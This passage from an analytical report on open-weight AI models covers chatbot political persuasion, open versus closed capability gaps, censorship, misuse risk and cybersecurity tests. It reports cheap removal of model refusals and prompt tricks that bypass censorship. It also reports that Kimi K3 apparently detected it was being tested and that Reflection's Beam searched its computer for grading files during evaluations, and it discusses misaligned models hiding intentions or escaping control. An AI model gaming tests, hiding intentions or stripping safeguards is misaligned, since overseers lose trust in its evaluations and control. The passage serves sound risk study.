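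The incident is good evidence that someone inside a company can change a chatbot's political output with very little effort. It is also evidence that users notice a change this crude. A company that wanted to influence opinion would presumably be subtler, and researchers have tried to measure how well subtler influence could work.

### Conversations designed to persuade

Language models told to change people's minds usually do so somewhat when researchers pay those people to talk to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Averaged across versions of the set-up, the conversations moved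 them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one of the models a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Instructing a model to supply plenty of information made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and giving it personal details about the user added less than a point. The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. The researchers estimate that a model tuned for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be wrong, compared with 16% in the average version. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", and telling one model to make things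 up did not make it more convincing.

Similar results hold for elections. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during recent national campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which models argued for one of the two leading candidates. The models shifted preferences more than political video advertisements typically do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with a video in one experiment, on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a real advocate's video. However, the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns, so the models had more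 time to make their case.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders the same room to make their case. The persuaders argued for assigned positions on British policy in text chats, with cash prizes for the best. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

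| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it no longer outperformed the debaters. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

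These findings apply to people who agreed to hear an argument. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas few people open a chatbot to have their politics challenged.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation much closer to the one that worries people. They built their own chatbot service on top of existing models and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other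 groups had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some people in those groups also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. If one of the study's questions were treated as a ballot, the open conversation would change the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign would change it by one (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The hidden campaign's true effect on the ballot could therefore easily be zero.

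The tenfold gap probably somewhat overstates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, when its effect would have been strongest. If the effect faded as much in a month as those in the 2025 British experiments did, it would fall to roughly 0.14 SD, still about four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to give the chatbot more openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 when it persuaded openly. Among people who received at least one of these arguments, the estimated effect was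 only 0.068 standard deviations.

Users with the secretly instructed chatbot were a little more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they didn't use it less during the experiment. Suspicion probably also makes a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people who perceive a model as politically biased are harder for it to convince.

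The experiment may overstate how much chatbots change people's views, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to chat at least ten times a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. It may also understate the effect, because they changed only the system prompt. A developer could train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers across many subjects at once, although a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

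A company would have its best opportunity to influence users' political views when they raise politics themselves. Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, put elections and voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics and social issues in general at about 5.75%. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. An experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025) suggests that slanted answers can change opinions in such conversations. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people who talked with politically biased models shifted their policy opinions and budget choices towards the bias, even when it ran against their own party. Recognising the bias did little to prevent this shift.

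### How far the premise holds

The evidence that feeds direct people's attention is much stronger than the evidence that they change beliefs. An operator can decide which sources millions of people see, and on X this also changed opinions on a few current issues. There is no good evidence that it changes party loyalty, at least within a couple of months. The evidence therefore supports LeCun's warning about control of the "information diet" better than any claim that a platform's owner can make people vote a certain way.

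An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation could still matter, because a platform can apply a change to every user at once and keep it for years, and some elections are decided by less than a percentage point. No experiment has come near that scale. Years of exposure might add up to a larger effect, or people might adjust and the effect might level off.

Companies without the largest models can also build persuasive chatbots. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, but they would still need an audience, while the large chatbot companies already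 have users who come back every day with questions.

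## Does releasing weights spread control in practice?

Open-weight models can weaken the large AI companies only if they are good enough for people to switch to, and for most purposes they now are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

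The gap on any single day depends a lot on which models were released recently. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. On their own release days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so there is no obvious trend. Epoch AI instead averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. Its test is lenient because it treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average gap grows to six months.

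Open-weight models may be further behind closed ones than estimated. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by skill. In hacking, it is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarising a council meeting or drafting a leaflet, but it matters much more where power comes from being first, as it may in hacking or AI research.

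### Use, prices and origin

Releasing weights spreads control only if people use the released models, and until recently closed models got most of the use. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to MIT Sloan, they found that closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens, although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, argues that organisations miss out on a lot of value by overlooking open models.

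The shares on OpenRouter have since roughly reversed. In the blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified. Better open models probably explain much of the change. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

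But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models in minutes. The figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT, the people LeCun worries about. A large share on OpenRouter is good evidence that open-weight models compete well where switching is easy, but it reveals little about which companies' models answer the public's questions.

The discount for open-weight models has shrunk at the top of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for openness, reports that the best open-weight model in September cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Customers of an open-weight model can at least move to another host. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models") lists 19 companies that serve Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an order to Moonshot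 alone could not shut it down the way the June directive shut down Fable 5.

Most of the leading models come from one country. The table shows the top four on Artificial Analysis's list in November 2026, with two strong models from elsewhere. (The scores come from a different index than Raschka's.)

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
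| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Amazon narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models on 1 December by releasing Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, about three months behind K3.1 Pro. So releasing weights has given American companies serious rivals, but it has also made much of the world's open AI depend on a few companies under one government.

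### What stays concentrated

In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known case against equating openness with dispersed power. They accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend open models. But they argue that a few companies still decide what comes next, because those companies hold the computing power, the data and the standard development tools. They add that calling models open brings these companies free work from outside developers and arguments against regulation.

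Meta's latest release fits this description. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the weights for download from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The first three are the largest cloud companies, and the fourth now belongs to Nvidia, if Gladstein is right. Developers also run into the hardware problem. In the survey Mozilla published, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure.

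The claim that hardly anyone can train a successor needs qualifying, because catching up with a leading model takes far less computation than training the leading model did. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, took 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many, yet the two models score almost the same. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but the difference would be large even if that figure were several times too high.

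A final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, however. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the exploration beforehand remains expensive. If Chinese developers relied on distillation, as their American competitors allege, then open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, open developers depend on closed ones, but the closed developers can't keep their advantage for long, which limits their power.

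Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, in effect replies to Widder and colleagues with three examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Krikorian says that none of them asked permission or could have rented what they built.

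These examples show people gaining control over their own tools, but they don't answer the critics' point about who sets the direction of the field. An essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, predicts an oligopoly at the frontier that resembles today's cloud market, with a larger economy of open models around it whose revenue many companies share. On current evidence, that seems the most likely result. It would be good for the broadcaster, but the same companies would still control the largest chatbots.

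### Meta's change of policy

LeCun's remedy depends on somebody continuing to publish base models. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about used to be almost always Meta's Llamas. But in April 2026 Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model, and so for a time held back its best model.

Meta then partly reversed course. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open-source AI so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). An open-weight version of Muse Spark followed on 15 October, six months after the hosted version. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says allow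 many developers, though evidently not all, to use it for free.

Users kept the Llama models they had during those months, but anyone who wanted a current open-weight model had to go to another developer. There were several to choose from, but there may be fewer in future because publishing weights is a poor short-term investment. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its costs, so developers must be releasing weights for longer-term reasons. Those reasons can change with a company's strategy or finances. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to run short of funding, possibly before the end of that year.

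### What it takes to run a model yourself

Suppose a newsroom wants a capable model to search leaked documents without any outside company seeing them. It chooses Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, so at one byte per parameter the weights take up 816 GB.

Meta says that two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, with 512 GB of memory each, can hold the whole model. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives a starting price of $22,299, or about $44,600 for the pair. The model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, so it must read 42 GB from memory each time. At the 1.2 terabytes per second that Meta quotes for the chip, the pair can produce at most about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. That would be comfortable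 for one reporter but might be too slow for ten working at once.

The newsroom could instead rent the same model. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the price on the day after release as $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written at all five hosting companies. If the newsroom had the model read 10 million tokens of documents and write 500,000 every working day, it would pay $14.63 a day, or about $3,700 a year. At that rate, renting would take about twelve years to cost as much as buying the two Macs, not counting the electricity and staff time needed to run them.

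A laptop with 24 GB of memory can run a much smaller model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB when compressed to half a byte each.

| | Small model on a laptop | Large model on two Macs | Large model, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark Open |
| Memory for the weights | 13.5 GB | 816 GB | None of one's own |
| Cost | One well-equipped laptop | About $44,600 | About $3,700 a year |
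| Who could see the documents | The newsroom | The newsroom | The newsroom and the host |

Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and heavy compression may lower its score a little further. It can probably summarise and translate well enough, but a reporter should not trust it to work through a thousand documents alone. Neither set-up can run K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,400 GB of memory even at half a byte per parameter, while the two Macs have 1,024 GB.

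Self-hosting a strong model gives an organization secrecy and independence, but most activist groups can't afford it, though a national newspaper can. These groups can either run a weak model privately on a laptop or give up that privacy to use a strong model on somebody else's computer.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so people who adopt these models to escape one party's control over what a model says may end up subject to another's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Chinese rules that require companies to filter what they publish, including the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and the 2020 provisions on online content. Developers comply partly by filtering the hosted service and partly by training the model, and a downloaded copy keeps only the effects of the training.

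A developer's training can still limit what a model says after its weights are released. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors, most of them on subjects sensitive in China, and traced the censorship to the model itself. Smaller models distilled from R1 inherited some of it. The researchers could get round most of the censorship with a simple change to the prompt, so this kind of refusal is a weak barrier for a user who notices it.

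Users may not notice when a model censors by omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, but its final answers left out sensitive material that had appeared in its visible reasoning, and sometimes substituted phrases typical of state media such as the *People's Daily*. The answers differed most from the reasoning when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people. Gladstein's dissident, who wants help with a protest, would therefore be asking about one of the subjects on which DeepSeek is least candid.

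Western models also withhold some political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or selective omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. The models aren't equivalent, because a company's caution about its customers differs from a legal duty to a one-party state, but a user can't find an unedited model by choosing the right country.

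Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from R1 in February 2025. It collected about 300 topics that R1 avoided, retrained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them, and released the new weights as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the model now answered such questions and reasoned as well as before. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) also found that the censorship stayed removed in a 70-billion-parameter version, but refusals in line with Chinese government positions returned when they compressed it. This is a problem for people whose computers are too small to run the uncompressed model.

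Releasing weights gives most people a choice between developers who decide what a model will say. Replacing the original developer's decisions entirely requires an organisation with the money and skill to retrain the model, and users who trust that organisation more than the original developer. Retraining also works best on refusals, which are easy to find. Omissions are harder to correct because someone first has to know what is missing.

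In LeCun's comparison with newspapers, users get only a choice between editors, which is worth having when the editors are independent of each other. The developers of the four highest-scoring models in the November table all answer to the Chinese government. A newsroom can work around this by using Kimi for code and also putting questions about Chinese politics to Mistral or Inkling, but it will be relying on a weaker model for those questions.

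## What misuse does releasing weights make easier, and how much risk does it add?

The safety objection to release is that people can misuse a model once its developer no longer controls it. The developer's filters and monitoring don't cover a downloaded copy, and nobody can recall it. Whoever holds the copy can also train out its refusals, much as Perplexity removed R1's political censorship. An old release can become more capable as people build better tools around it.

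The evidence that people can remove refusals is strong. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a version of gpt-oss that hardly ever refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse, cites a case in which cutting a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1% cost less than $200. Most people don't need to do this work themselves, because hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

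Wallace and colleagues found that much of the improvement in their biology version of gpt-oss came from letting it browse the web. Anyone can connect a new tool to old weights, so a developer's tests on release day can't fully establish what the model will be able to do two years later.

All this makes a released model harder to control than a hosted one, but releasing it adds less risk if a similar hosted model would answer harmful requests anyway. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. Two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But across the whole test, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest.

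### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. The table applies the six steps to one of the paper's own examples, sexual images made of a real person without their consent.

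| Step | Question | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models? | People used Photoshop and face-swapping tools first; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Platforms can remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across sites |
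| Added risk | What do open models change? | One person can fine-tune a model to depict a particular victim, and others can then use it without any skill |
| Ease of defence | How well could society adapt? | Poorly: the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can act against models made for abuse |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Better safeguards on future models won't affect old ones, and abusers may move to encrypted or anonymous services |

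Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk of abuse imagery. People had already used them to make vast numbers of these images, with real victims, and a closed developer could have blocked many of the requests. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police. Of the harms in this section, abuse imagery has the clearest link to open weights. But it comes mostly from image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so it is a weak argument against releasing a text-only model.

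The framework is less useful for threats that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, they found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study's conclusion about the danger may still be correct.

### Fraud, propaganda and terrorist plots

Criminals have used language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Cloned voices may be harder to stop, since a phone call from a supposed relative doesn't pass through an email filter.

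The automated fake news that OpenAI feared in 2019 is now easy to produce, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that even a small open-weight model could make it persuasive. Propagandists still need an audience, so the added risk probably comes mostly from those who already have a network of fake accounts or a large following.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The published total doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, or identify attacks that would have failed without AI. It is evidence that terrorists use AI, but it can't be used to work out what releasing weights added.

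Better figures will be hard to get because the developer of an open-weight model normally can't see what people do with their copies. A lack of recorded misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what a determined attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing to train it further. Taking that attacker's role, they made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking, and released neither.

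The biology version did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version also scored below o3.

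OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

These tests were much more demanding than asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. They may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. But the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and a patient attacker might do better. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI measured itself against "a moving target" and made the decision without external oversight. SecureBio's involvement in the testing only partly addresses this objection, since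 OpenAI still made the decision. However, the same critics note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Assessments of marginal risk share a general problem, which is that the baseline moves as more models are released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with earlier open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then compared Meta's own model with gpt-oss and others, found that it did no better, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. In November 2026 the American start-up Reflection AI compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others, including gpt-oss and Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase in the threat over similar open-weight models.

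A model rated "Limited" can therefore still be capable. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models. All 13 scored above 31%, which is better than the median expert biologist did on questions in their own field, so Beam was not unusual in beating that expert score.

Suppose each new release makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it. Each developer could truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten releases the attack would be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own method, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one being a clear jump.

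A developer can reply that withholding its model would achieve nothing if an equally capable one is already available. This is a good defence of one release but a poor defence of a series of releases, because every developer can use it, and it gets easier to use after somebody makes a reckless release. To avoid this, developers would have to compare a new model with a fixed danger level as well as with its rivals, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, since people may fine-tune the model later.

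### From test scores to a working virus

A model that outscores biologists on a test may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps such people, one with tasks at a computer and the other with laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI users also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

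In the laboratory, the difference was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

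Many experts had expected a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, which the best open-weight models have since overtaken. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

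Both teams used closed models, so neither measured how much risk releasing weights adds. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that an open-weight model of equal ability would have added little for these users in mid-2025. That may no longer be true. Anthropic now diverts risky biology requests to a weaker model, whereas ten of the 13 open models in Reflection's tests refused at most 36% of high-risk biology requests, even with their safeguards intact. As closed models become harder to misuse, releasing an equally capable open model adds more risk.

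Reflection also ran its own small trial, in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't support that conclusion. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. With twenty participants this may have been luck, but even rare successes matter when a single attacker could do enormous damage.

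AI's help with biological knowledge is well documented, but a biological attack made possible by open weights is still a projection. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

### Could society react after a first disaster?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that the first serious biological attack could be very large. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he argues that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and that sufficiently capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case, such as the American Covid vaccine programme. Amodei doesn't want a ban on open-weight models,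 but he rejects the assumption that broad access to AI must help defenders more. He says tests before release should settle the question.

Scott Alexander is less worried about waiting. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens, so campaigners should use their political capital on early action only where a small first disaster would come too late as a warning. He thinks criminal hacking will give plenty of warning. Bioterrorism scares him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects a government to ban everything after the first AI-assisted anthrax letters kill two people.

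Alexander himself supplies what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the period when it would still be small. If attempts happen at random at a rate of λ per year, and that period lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

P = e^(−λT)

If, to use invented rates, there is an average of one attempt every two years, the chance of no attempt in a one-year period is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At two attempts a year, it falls to about 14%. Alexander expects something closer to the higher rate because he thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. He adds that hacking alone should alarm people enough.

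Alexander reasons mostly from anthrax, ricin and botulinum, which don't spread from person to person, so a clumsy attack stays small. Amodei is worried about contagious viruses, and even a first attack with one of those might not stay small. A ban can't remove the weights people already have, so reacting works only if the models released before the first disaster can't be used to cause a far worse one, even with the better tools that people will later build around them. Alexander's bet seems reasonable for most hacking and fraud, but it is a bad one for a model that could really help someone make a pandemic virus.

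### Models that escape control

AI could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to misuse it. A misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might resist correction or act against people. If its weights were released, its developer couldn't correct or switch off downloaded copies. Alexander also points out that anyone can retrain an open-weight model that started out well behaved.

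He nevertheless thinks open weights add little to this danger. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, he says, so the big companies don't have a solution that hobbyists could ruin. If the companies do find one, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which would give them time to warn people and prepare. By Raschka's measure, the lead was only about three months in December 2026. Alexander acknowledges that his wait-and-react argument doesn't apply here, because a superintelligent model that meant to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready.

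Released weights also let outsiders look for misalignment. Kapoor and colleagues say that weights are essential for some research on AI safety and on how models work internally. They also say that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which outsiders can't repeat experiments on them. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, tested Kimi K3 partly on its published weights and found several times as much misaligned behaviour in one set-up as in another. In nearly every case, K3 also showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Some of its apparent refusals came from the hosting company's filters instead of the model, which is hard to determine without the weights.

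Reflection reports that during biology tests, Beam searched the computer it was working on for files that might contain the grading criteria or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Because Beam's weights are public, other researchers can try to find out why it does this and whether retraining stops it.

For today's models, the value of this research probably outweighs the small added risk of losing control of a released copy. The balance would be different for a model that could copy itself to new computers and keep working without human help. Outsiders might well be the first to discover that such a model was misaligned, but by then its developer could no longer withdraw it.

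## Do open-weight models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity?

Researchers have measured hacking better than any other kind of misuse, because they can build a network, let a model attack it and record how far it gets. Hacking is also the kind of misuse in which harmful skills are hardest to separate from useful ones. A vulnerability is a software mistake that lets an outsider do something they shouldn't be able to do, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. A company checking its own code looks for the same vulnerabilities as an attacker, and it may write an exploit to find out how serious one is. A model that is good at this work can help either, so the dispute is about who gains more when anyone can download it.

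### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as cryptography or attacking a website. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts per task.

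The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a way into the network and must work through a chain of 32 steps without help. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours.

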